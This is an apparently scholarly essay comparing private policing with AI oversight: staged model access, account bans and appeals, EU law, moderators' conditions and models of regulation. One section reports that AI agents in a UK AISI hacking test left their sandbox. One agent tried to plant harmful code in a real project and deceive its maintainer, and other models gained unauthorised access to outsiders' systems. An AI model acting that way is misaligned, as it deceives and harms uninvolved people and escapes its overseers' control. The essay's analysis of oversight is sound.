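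In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the change. The programme now has three levels of access. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the level that permits simulated attacks. People outside the programme use models whose safeguards "block most cyber work" (Anthropic, *Expanding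 the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). These safeguards can also hinder a small firm trying to secure its own code.

Glasswing can help outsiders much more than the Mexican trackers did, because organisations use the same software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits. Most people who use computers use the partners' products, so much of the protection extends to outsiders even if only the partners can use the model.

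Protection spreads only if someone writes and installs the fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects (whose code anyone can use) and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, finding flaws appears to have become much easier than repairing them.

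Publishing a flaw can protect most outsiders but expose those who are slowest to update. By convention, as Anthropic explains, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or around 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update. Attackers can then study the published details and target anyone who hasn't. A large bank with a full-time security team will probably be ready, but a clinic that relies on a part-time technician may not be.

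In October, Anthropic (2026) tried to reach some of those left out by launching free scans for open-source projects and a programme for defenders of critical infrastructure. It acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

Nobody has yet measured displacement from Glasswing. A reasonable test would compare attacks on partners' products with attacks on similar products from companies outside the programme, before and after April 2026. Researchers would have to account for the general increase in AI-assisted attacks, and for better tools revealing attacks that would once have gone unnoticed.

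### The case for starting with a few

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals. The argument for staged access is that giving defenders the model first would let them fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months and thought some might release them without such safeguards.

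This is a good argument for delay, and it also supports choosing partners by how many people depend on them. In the example of 100 organisations, protecting the 30 whose failure would do the most harm could be worthwhile even if attackers moved on to the rest. A lottery or an auction would be open to more applicants but probably protect fewer people.

The argument becomes weaker the longer the arrangement lasts. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools, but it had around 200 partners after the June expansion. If the number in need were 200,000, the programme would have reached 0.1 per cent of them. The head start may also be short. In Anthropic's November comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored about the same on a cybersecurity test as Anthropic's previous Mythos model, although the two companies' scores came from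 different tasks.

Anthropic decides which applicants get access, and it has reasons besides public safety to favour some of them. It sells its own security product and has commercial relationships with several launch partners, so its position is similar to that of an evaluator paid by the developer it evaluates. There is no evidence that it has favoured anyone on commercial grounds, and its stated criteria are sensible. But the new state laws on AI auditors don't cover access to models, so a hospital that Anthropic turned down couldn't use them to demand an explanation.

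### Whether the state would protect everyone

Critics usually object that security clubs replace a service for everyone with a service for members. But Cooper-Knock and colleagues argue that the police also serve a limited public, which they have helped to create. If they are right, Glasswing should be compared with the protection that governments actually provide.

The argument fits the case rather well, because Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people and so in effect defined a public made up of the users of very large systems. A government agency would probably have drawn up its own list of critical infrastructure, which would also have left out the dental clinic.

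State involvement has already reduced the number of organisations with access at least once. After the June expansion, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, a later version of the model. When it relented, Anthropic restored access for some American organisations. According to the Korean summary, the next version, Mythos 5.1, is open only to some vetted American organisations until October. The intervention thus appears to have favoured the American public over the wider group of members Anthropic had announced.

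Still, someone the police neglect can complain to an elected representative, vote or sometimes sue, while a company outside Glasswing can only apply again. This difference matters less to foreigners. Australians can't vote in US elections and have no seat on Anthropic's board, so they would be outsiders whether the US government or Anthropic decided who received the model.

Gonzalez-Navarro suggested, based on the Mexican thefts, that when criminals move easily between states, a higher level of government should take responsibility, because it would count the losses on both sides of the border. Mexico's national government could do this. But hackers and AI agents cross national borders more easily than stolen Fords cross state lines, and no government has authority over both the companies inside these clubs and all the people outside them.

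## Power over users and bystanders

When Anthropic leaves a company out of Project Glasswing, it withholds a service the company never had, but private monitors also act on people directly. They can read a user's conversations, close the account and report the user to the police, and their tests can reach third parties' computers. Private security guards have held comparable power over shoppers for decades, mostly without special authority from the state.

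### Where guards get their power

According to *The Private Police* (Sklansky, 1999), American security guards work under a mixture of contract terms, local regulations and the ordinary law of assault, trespass and false imprisonment. The constitutional rules on searches and questioning hardly apply to them. A court may exclude evidence that a police officer found in an unlawful search, but courts almost always admit what a guard finds. Police officers must also tell suspects in custody about the right to stay silent before questioning them, which guards don't have to do.

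Guards exercise the owner's property rights, so they may ask to look in a bag and turn away anyone who refuses. Employees and tenants have often agreed to further conditions in their contracts.

Guards also have the ordinary citizen's right to make an arrest, which in most American states is nearly as wide as an officer's. Suppose a guard has good grounds to think a man has stolen a car, and detains him. The guard isn't liable for false arrest if somebody else stole the car, but is liable if nobody did. An officer wouldn't be liable in either case. Most states also have a "merchant's privilege", which lets store detectives briefly hold suspected shoplifters.

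Courts have generally asked whether a guard had official powers, and paid less attention to what the guard was doing. *The Paradox of Private Policing* (Joh, 2004) traces this to cases such as *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), in which a guard at a segregated amusement park arrested five Black students who refused to leave. The Supreme Court overturned their convictions because the guard wore a deputy sheriff's badge and presented himself as a deputy. It didn't decide whether the Constitution would have applied without the badge, but lower courts have mostly held that it wouldn't. In 1980, for example, a court in Washington, DC, refused to exclude from evidence a stolen blouse that a store detective found in a customer's purse after watching her through the slats of a fitting-room door.

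In *Constitutional Limits on Private Policing and the State's Allocation of Force*, Enion (2009) argues that the Bill of Rights should bind some private police, because the state remains responsible for force that meets a public demand for order. The courts' contrary position has some merit, because a shopkeeper has rights too, and a customer whom a guard wrongly detains can sue. Sklansky points out that many reformers want to regulate the public police in much the same way, through lawsuits and legislation.

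Lawsuits work only if people bring them and others can learn from the results. Sklansky found no reported judgment, verdict or settlement involving the two largest private patrol companies in Southern California, and took this as a sign of the industry's secrecy. He also cites a 1980s survey in which half of 194 police officers in two counties had personal experience of guards exceeding their authority.

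Joh spent time with the private police of a large commercial property, who had nearly 300 cameras inside the buildings and electronic records of when each employee entered. City police would have had to question witnesses to learn as much about someone's movements, but the guards could demand the information as a condition of entry. Joh saw no arrests. When about 75 people gathered the night before a concert, guards politely moved them into lines behind barriers, and they obeyed because they wanted to see the concert.

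### Control at Disney World

Twenty years earlier, Shearing and Stenning's *From the Panopticon to Disney World* (1984) had described Disney World as a place that ran almost entirely on this kind of control. (The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching.) Smiling employees direct each driver to a parking space. On the monorail platform, attendants sort the crowd into pens, each holding enough people to fill one compartment, and keep families together, which leaves parents on hand to control their children. Fountains and flower beds steer people towards some places and away from others.

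Every employee watches for disorder while visibly doing another job. Visitors cooperate because most instructions also serve their comfort or safety, and few notice the policing.

Shearing's daughter got a blister and took off her shoes. Within ten yards, a guard dressed as a Bahamian police officer told them that, for visitors' safety, nobody could walk barefoot. They replied that she would be safer without shoes. The guard said that Disney decided what was safe on Disney property, and that he would have to escort them out if she didn't comply. She chose to put her shoes back on and hurt her heel rather than leave.

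The guard did give a reason, but it didn't fit the case, and he offered no way to challenge it. The girl's consent is also somewhat doubtful, since she gave it to avoid losing her day out. The park would have had much less power over her if she had found it boring. Shearing and Stenning didn't measure how much disorder the design prevented, so their essay is better evidence of how such control works than of its effectiveness. Disney World has since adopted pervasive location monitoring, which *Technofuturism in Play* (2023) examines.

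### House rules for AI services

An AI company controls the accounts and the computers behind them, so people use its service on its terms. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated tools and human reviewers that monitor activity, and sanctions ranging from a warning to the loss of the account. OpenAI also asks some users to prove their identity with an ID document.

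Anthropic monitors its users too. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated usage policy violations and creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. A user can therefore lose an account because of where they opened it, regardless of how they used it.

OpenAI tells the police when it thinks conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. If a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI reports a user voluntarily, it applies its own criteria, within the limits of privacy law.

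American courts usually treat a company's search of its own service as private, much as they treat a store detective's. Constitutional limits may apply only once the material reaches a public body. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's automatic filter flagged an image attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it. A federal appeals court held that the centre counted as a governmental body and that opening the email was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

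Firms build some of their control into the model's answers, where it is easy to miss. After a backlash, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A user who doesn't know about a downgrade may think the model is bad at the task, and won't know there is anything to complain about.

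### A wrongly flagged novelist

Suppose a French novelist uses ChatGPT for several weeks to plot a thriller about an attack on a courthouse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company looks for warning signs across long conversations as well as in single messages. This can reveal a plan that no single message would give away, but the novelist's plot may look much like a real plan.

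Trained reviewers then assess the flagged conversation in context. OpenAI doesn't specify whether they are employees or contractors, so suppose they work for a trust-and-safety vendor. A reviewer with a long queue recommends a ban after missing the message that mentions the novel. The table shows what OpenAI promises the novelist in its policies at each stage, excluding any rights she has under European law.

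| Stage | Reasons for her | Evidence for her | Decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the conversation | None promised | None promised | No |
| The vendor reviews it | None promised | None promised | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI closes the account | It "may" give details and reasons | No promise to show the conversation at issue | Yes, if the reviewer's assessment decides the matter |
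| She appeals | No promise to explain the result | She can add information but has no promise of seeing OpenAI's | Not guaranteed |
| OpenAI considers telling the police | No promise to tell her | None promised | OpenAI describes an in-depth investigation |

OpenAI's descriptions of the appeal differ slightly. In April it wrote that it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome, but in its May policy it wrote only that it "may reassess". The novelist could clear up the mistake by sending her publisher's contract, but only if she guessed that the courthouse was the problem. If she thought OpenAI suspected payment fraud, she might send her bank statements instead.

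Anthropic has an appeal form that banned users can reach by logging in to the closed account. It also lets people banned from its consumer plans export their data. A banned novelist, for example, could recover her notes and search them for whatever had led to the ban.

In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin so that a doctor could look at it. Google flagged the picture as child abuse, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022. Although the police had much greater power over him, he couldn't get anyone to reverse Google's decision.

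Published figures don't show how common such mistakes are. According to its *Platform Security* (2025), Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4 per cent of those appealed. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site and a fairly weak source, quotes other Anthropic figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes, or about 3 per cent.

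The number of account bans rose from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and an earlier edition. Many of these accounts may belong to fraudsters who open them in bulk and never appeal. A low success rate for appeals could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were superficial. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones, to find out which.

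OpenAI publishes no comparable table of bans and appeals, according to No AI Lockout. The site does quote OpenAI's figure of 107,817 reports in the second half of 2025 to the CyberTipline, an American hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's April account of its referrals to police over violence gives no total.

### Which European rights reach a chatbot

The novelist might do better under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has strict rules for platforms' auditors. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act on 31 August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

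ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million, but it might not have been classified as a search engine because it writes answers instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users and still treat it as a search engine.

ChatGPT falls under the Act's heaviest duties because it is a search engine, but these duties mostly concern risks to society. The rights that would help an individual banned user depend on whether it also stores information for users or spreads it to the public.

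| Duty under the Act | Who has it | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain moderation rules and apply them with regard to users' rights | All online intermediaries, including search engines | Yes |
| Give reasons for closing an account over a user's content | Services that store users' information | Arguably, for saved conversations |
| Handle complaints free of charge, and not by automated means alone | Platforms that spread users' information to the public | Perhaps, for its public features |
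| Take part in dispute settlement by a certified outside body | Platforms that spread users' information to the public | Perhaps, for its public features |
| Assess and reduce risks to society, and pay for a yearly audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |

The novelist has a good argument that ChatGPT stores her conversations and that OpenAI therefore owes her reasons. OpenAI would have to give the facts behind the decision, say whether it used automated tools, and explain how she could contest the decision. She has a weaker claim to the complaint procedure and the outside body, because she never published anything through ChatGPT. A user who lost a chatbot he had shared in OpenAI's public GPT Store would have a stronger claim to both. The outside body's decision still wouldn't bind OpenAI, though either side could go to court.

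Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the classification raises to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

European data protection law may fill part of the gap. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and usually gives the person affected a right to human intervention. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this rule to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, and found that Uber hadn't shown its human review was more than symbolic. A novelist who relies on ChatGPT for her work might be able to show that losing her account had an effect comparable to a driver's loss of income, but someone who uses it to plan dinners probably couldn't.

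### The people who do the reviewing

AI companies contract out some of this enforcement. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes, for example, that an outside search provider blocks certain web addresses at Anthropic's direction. Other contractors employ people to read or watch the material, which can harm the workers.

In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to help build a safety filter for ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care.

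Kenyan courts have examined a similar arrangement at Facebook. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year, after Sama gave up the work and Meta moved it to another contractor, Majorel. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them. Meta replied that it had never employed them and that Kenyan courts had no power over it.

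In June 2023 a Kenyan judge found in an interim ruling that Meta was the principal employer of the content moderators suing it, and that the contractors were its agents. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases against Meta go ahead. A psychiatrist assessed 144 of the moderators for the litigation and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for the assessment, so the rate among moderators in general may be lower.

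These rulings suggest that a court may consider who controls the work, not just what the contract says. The novelist should have less trouble than the moderators on this point, because her contract is with OpenAI, which still has obligations to her when a vendor reads her messages. It would be harder for her to find out what went wrong, because OpenAI would have the vendor's recommendation but might not know how long the reviewer spent on the case, and she would have no contract with the vendor.

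Reviewers' working conditions also affect users. A vendor that earns a fixed fee for each case makes more money if its reviewers read less of each conversation. A reviewer who has spent the morning reading descriptions of child abuse may also be less patient with a user's long thriller.

### Strangers in the path of a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise to measure several AI models' abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI (2026) later confirmed that the people targeted had no connection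 to the evaluation.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Open access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

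Unlike the novelist, who had accepted OpenAI's terms, the maintainer had not agreed to anything, so neither property nor contract gave AISI any authority over him. AISI had permission to test only within its own systems. It owed people outside them at least reasonable care in containing the agents and a prompt warning if the agents got out.

AISI handled the warning fairly well. Before publishing anything, it told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other people affected and published a technical report. It planned an outside review by METR, which meant a private nonprofit would inspect a public body.

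When private tests go wrong, the outsiders affected may not be warned for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic did not find one case, from January 2026, until August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The affected organisation therefore went about seven months without a warning from Anthropic. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

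Because AISI is a public body, a minister had to explain its incident to Parliament. In September the responsible minister, Narayan (2026), acknowledged in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented it and the similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October a House of Commons committee questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee questioned four AI companies on the same day, so Parliament can examine private testers too, but no minister has to answer for what they do.

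None of this gave the maintainer a procedure he could start himself. He could not order an inquiry, and he would struggle to win damages for an evening spent dealing with software he had taken for a persistent stranger. Britain's ombudsman for government departments takes complaints through members of Parliament, which would be little help if he lived abroad. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and inadequate means of redress. AISI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents voluntarily.

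AISI's public status may even have added to the danger. AISI could switch off the safeguards because developers trusted it as a testing partner, and most private testers presumably find that permission harder to get. Its status made it more accountable after the incident but did not protect the maintainer beforehand.

### The case for discretion

Companies have good reasons not to give every user a hearing before they act. A two-day delay could be disastrous if someone is using a model to plan an attack, or if a runtime monitor detects an agent deleting a stranger's files. But the need for speed is only a reason to act before explaining, just as police officers arrest people before a court hears the case.

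The number of bans is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 950,000 hours, or roughly 950 people working full time. Reviewing only appeals would take much less work, and most of the fraudsters would never appeal. At the appeal rate of late 2024, those bans would produce about 370,000 appeals. Spending half an hour on each would occupy roughly 190 people, whom a company of Anthropic's size could afford to employ.

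Firms usually give users little explanation because they want to keep their detection methods secret. A spammer who learns exactly which signal exposed him will avoid it next time. The Digital Services Act partly allows for this by not requiring services to give reasons when they act against deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. But OpenAI could tell the novelist that her conversations about a courthouse led to the ban without revealing how its software found them. A real attacker would learn little from such an explanation, because the ban would already have shown that OpenAI had noticed something.

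Reports to the police are harder to disclose. If OpenAI told a dangerous user that it had contacted the police, he might destroy evidence or act sooner. It could tell him once the police had finished their inquiries, but the police might not tell OpenAI when they had finished. OpenAI could safely publish the number of referrals and, with the police's help, the share that turned out to be mistaken.

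Privacy is an argument for fewer human reviewers. Some people would rather accept a machine's mistake than have a stranger read what they told a chatbot about their marriage, and an outside appeal body would add another reader. Users who appealed could choose which conversations to release, but they have no such choice earlier, when the company's reviewer reads whatever the software has flagged.

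Testers have their own reasons to keep incidents quiet. AISI told GitHub about the harmful code before it told the public, which let GitHub start removing the code before anyone could copy it. That justifies keeping an incident from the public for the days or weeks a clean-up takes, but not from the people whose systems the agents had reached.

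## Who should steer private policing

Someone has to decide how long a tester may keep an incident confidential, who may do the testing, and where an injured third party can complain. Criminologists have argued for decades about whether the state should make these decisions for private police, and their positions translate fairly directly into institutions for AI. The positions differ mainly over who should make the final decision when a private body's interests conflict with the public's.

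### The state as one node among several

In *Governing Security* (2003), Les Johnston and Clifford Shearing argued that researchers should find out who is in charge of security in a given place rather than assume it is the state. Scott Burris, Peter Drahos and Shearing developed the idea in *Nodal Governance* (2005). On this view, the state is one node among several, and not always the strongest.

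Nodal theorists divide a node into four parts (mentalities, technologies, resources and institutions), which also helps to explain why some nodes are weak. An association of dental clinics might worry about AI-assisted break-ins and have an office and a committee, but lack a way to test a model and the money to hire someone who can. Nodal theorists would try to supply the missing parts. They assume that many bodies already govern security, whether or not the state approves, and add that people close to a problem often understand it better than officials do.

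One encouraging example is the "peace committees" that Lister and Jones describe in Zwelethemba, a South African township, where residents worked out their own solutions to local problems. Public money could pay for similar efforts elsewhere, through grants or vouchers that poor communities could spend on security. Stiernstedt, Button and colleagues report in *The 'three pillars model of regulation'* that Toronto housing estates that the police had largely abandoned bought protection from a private firm, Intelligarde, and became significantly safer.

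The usual objection is that weak nodes stay weak, because a grant doesn't make powerful bodies listen. Holley and Shearing reply that weak nodes can enlist stronger ones. They cite patent offices in developing countries, which improved their position against multinational companies by getting outsiders to help examine applications. But companies need a patent office's approval, and the dental clinics have no such leverage because an AI developer needs nothing from an association of dentists.

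Holley and Shearing accept that nodal theory may lack a model of how security should be governed. The theory is good for identifying who has power over an AI evaluation, but much less useful for deciding who should have it.

### A state that anchors the rest

In *Civilizing Security*, Loader and Walker argue that the democratic state is indispensable. They regard security as a "thick" public good, which both depends on trust between strangers and helps to create it. Markets tend to give the most protection to the richest people, who are often at the least risk. In their view, only a political authority that recognises every citizen's claim can correct this, so the state must authorise and oversee private policing. They call this arrangement *anchored pluralism*, which allows as many kinds of provider as possible while the state keeps priority over them.

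States can be captured or abusive, which is the obvious difficulty with having them steer private policing. Loader and Walker admit this in *The democratic governance of security* (2007), a later chapter of their book, which lists the state's tendencies to meddle, take sides, impose cultural orthodoxy and act stupidly.

China's rules for generative AI, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values", show how official testing could serve a government's politics. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes the accompanying technical standard, under which a developer must prepare at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. This standard is clearer than most Western AI audits, but the same procedure can screen for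 political dissent as well as bomb recipes.

Loader and Walker reply that the state must itself be "civilized" through public argument, democratic scrutiny and constitutional limits. They also want the state to contain varied institutions that can check one another. Britain has some of this oversight for AI, since a parliamentary committee questioned the AI Security Institute after its agents had reached third parties' systems. The reply is less reassuring where courts and legislatures are weak, and people who think state policing has only ever served a limited public will doubt it everywhere.

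A government that stays out of private policing isn't neutral, because even without an AI regulator, its courts would normally enforce an evaluator's promise to keep a developer's secrets.

### The Patten Commission's policing board

Northern Ireland once had a plan for a public body with authority over policing as a whole. After the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the British government appointed an independent commission on policing there, chaired by the former Conservative minister Chris Patten and including Shearing. In its report of September 1999, the commission proposed a "Policing Board". It chose that name because the board would supervise the police and also consider what other people and organisations could contribute to public safety.

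The commission also wanted district boards. The Irish Times' *Partnership boards 'not a recipe for recruiting terrorists' to police* reported that each would be a committee of the local council, with a majority of elected members, and would meet the police commander every month. Councils could raise a small local tax for the boards to spend on extra services from the police, other public agencies or private firms. Statewatch's *Patten's radical model of policing is emasculated in Police (Northern Ireland) Bill* pointed out that people in poor areas could then obtain extra security, as richer people already did, but under democratic control.

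This plan combined the two theories. It gave weak communities money and a forum, as nodal theorists recommend, and put a public authority above all the providers, as Loader and Walker would.

Opponents feared that paramilitaries would gain influence through the district boards, but Patten called this scaremongering. In 2000 ministers responded to each proposal in the *Patten Report* with an implementation plan, and Parliament passed a police act. The act created a Policing Board with considerable power over the police, including the power to appoint the chief constable. But the new district partnerships were mainly consultative, and Parliament left out the power for councils to buy extra policing, such as patrols. If a council refused to set up a partnership, the government could have the Policing Board do it and charge the council a quarter of the cost.

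The Oversight Commissioner for Policing Reform tracked progress on the Patten Commission's 175 recommendations until *Report 19* (2007). Private guards came under a different regulator, Britain's Security Industry Authority, which began licensing them in Northern Ireland in 2009. The district partnerships' successors can fund local safety projects, a modest version of what Patten had in mind.

Northern Ireland therefore provides evidence about a board that oversees a police force, but very little about one that also oversees private policing. Its experience does suggest that politicians find a police-only board much easier to create. The police already belonged to the state and almost everyone agreed that they needed reform, whereas few voters were demanding public control of security guards.

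Loader proposed something similar for England and Wales in 2000. His policing commissions, partly elected and partly appointed, would license providers, monitor standards and pay for extra policing in neglected areas. Lister and Jones are sympathetic, and add that such a regulator must not itself buy policing. This is one reason they would not give the job to elected police and crime commissioners, who buy services in the market they would be regulating.

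### Cleansing, communalising and civilising

Reformers also disagree about what is wrong with the security market. *How can we better align private security with the public interest?* (Loader and White, 2017) sorts earlier proposals into two models and adds a third. The *cleansing* model would remove dishonest or incompetent sellers. The *communalising* model would give poorer buyers more purchasing power. Loader and White's own *civilising* model would impose duties to the public that are not in any contract.

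| Model | Whom it regulates | Main tools | A version for AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleansing | Sellers | Licences, standards and codes of practice | A register that strikes off dishonest auditors | Honest sellers can still ignore people who don't pay |
| Communalising | Buyers | Local budgets and participation | A grant for a clinics' association to commission tests | A budget doesn't give the association access to the model |
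| Civilising | Sellers and buyers | Dialogue and agreed public duties, with rules in reserve | Evaluators, developers and a regulator agree what they owe outsiders | The agreements may be too soft to enforce |

Loader and White think the first two models both wrongly assume that the public interest will be protected automatically once sellers are honest and buyers have money. The criticism applies equally to AI evaluators.

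Under the civilising model, everyone the market affects would have a say in how it works. The regulator would write memoranda of understanding with the bodies best placed to fix a problem, and trade associations would pass the duties on to individual firms. Stiernstedt and colleagues imagine a shopping mall beside a poorly protected housing estate. Some of the mall's guards could patrol the estate when the mall is quiet. Similarly, an AI evaluator with two free weeks could test a system for a rural hospital.

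They doubt that trade associations could bring this about, because the mall's security manager decides where the guards go. Similarly, the AI Evaluator Forum can commit its members to good behaviour, but the AI developer decides what those members can see.

Loader and White had placed Mark Button, Tim Prenzler and Rick Sarre among the cleansers. Writing with Stiernstedt, they object that they have always wanted more than the removal of "bad apples", and propose three "pillars" of their own. The first would raise standards across the industry. The second would move resources to people with less protection, perhaps through a tax on private security. The third would give private guards legal duties to the public. In Sweden, for example, a police officer can take command of certain specially trained guards, who must then put the public's needs first. Most schemes for AI auditors include no comparable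 duty to the public.

### Buyers, insurers and competition

On the market view, much of this oversight is unnecessary because clients can drop a bad provider faster than any regulator could close one. Insurers also have their own reasons to inspect, since they pay when something goes wrong, and competitors are glad to point out one another's failures.

Private policing has worked for some dangerous technologies. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered, and fire insurers later backed the laboratory that became UL, which still certifies electrical goods. Hadfield and Clark would leave problems like boiler explosions to private engineers, because everyone agrees they should be prevented. They think AI is different because many of its rules involve contested questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring tool, which engineers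 have no mandate to settle.

The market's main weakness is that buyers don't represent outsiders. Lister and Jones cite a study of a scheme in northern England that paid the police for extra patrols in one area. Residents of a neighbouring village, who had no part in the contract, felt that they had lost officers as a result and that crime had moved into their area.

Liability only partly solves this problem, although defenders of the market can argue that it is enough. If injured outsiders can sue the developer, its insurer has a reason to prevent harm to them, but only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the developer has $200 million of cover. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay no more than $2 million. The insurer would therefore expect to lose money if it spent $10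 million a year on preventing the accident, although society would gain a great deal.

### Six institutions for AI

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* listed competing designs for AI oversight, which by September 2026 ranged from markets of independent verification organizations to a government body that approves systems before release. It warned that a badly designed scheme might protect AI companies more than people. Six institutions represent most of the options between the state and the market.

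A *policing board for AI* would follow Patten's original idea. It would have authority over public testers such as the AI Security Institute as well as private evaluators, runtime monitoring firms and trust-and-safety vendors. It could take complaints from a user after a contractor wrongly recommended closing their account, or from the software maintainer whom a government test reached by accident. Because the board's remit would be so broad, its staff would need to understand both hacking tests and content moderation, and it might oversee neither well.

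An *audit overseer* would watch only the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, writes standards for them, inspects their past audits and can fine or ban them. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers pay for it, so its funding doesn't depend on the auditors' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" on this model, with the government giving final approval to its standards.

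The accounting board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after it obtained confidential inspection lists through former board staff. An AI overseer would recruit from an even smaller group of people.

*State-run evaluation* is the most direct form of anchored pluralism. Public employees test the models, and in the strictest version nobody may release a model without their approval. The agency doesn't depend on client fees, but it must have enough experts to keep up with the developers.

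Hadfield and Clark propose a system of licensed, competing private regulators. In their view, governments lack the technical skill to write good AI rules, and the industry bodies that have it lack democratic authority. The government would choose the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show they achieved it. Every company in the market would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, demand data and collect fines.

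These regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they delivered, because the government could suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the target. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, divided the work between government and private regulators in the same way. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing a regulator.

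The plan works best for frequent, countable harms. Suppose a good regulator allows a catastrophe once every 1,000 years on average, and a bad one allows it once every 100. After ten years, about 99 per cent of good regulators would have a clean record, but so would 90 per cent of bad ones. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could also test a regulator's procedures by attacking them. That would reveal much more than waiting for a disaster, but it requires the technical skill that governments are supposed to lack.

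How the government rewards regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market with a population of regulators, a population of AI companies, and a government that sets the regulators' incentives. Paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn to behave well when regulators check carefully, so careful regulators earn little and stop investing in better tests. In the model, it is better to pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This again depends on the government's ability to detect what regulators missed.

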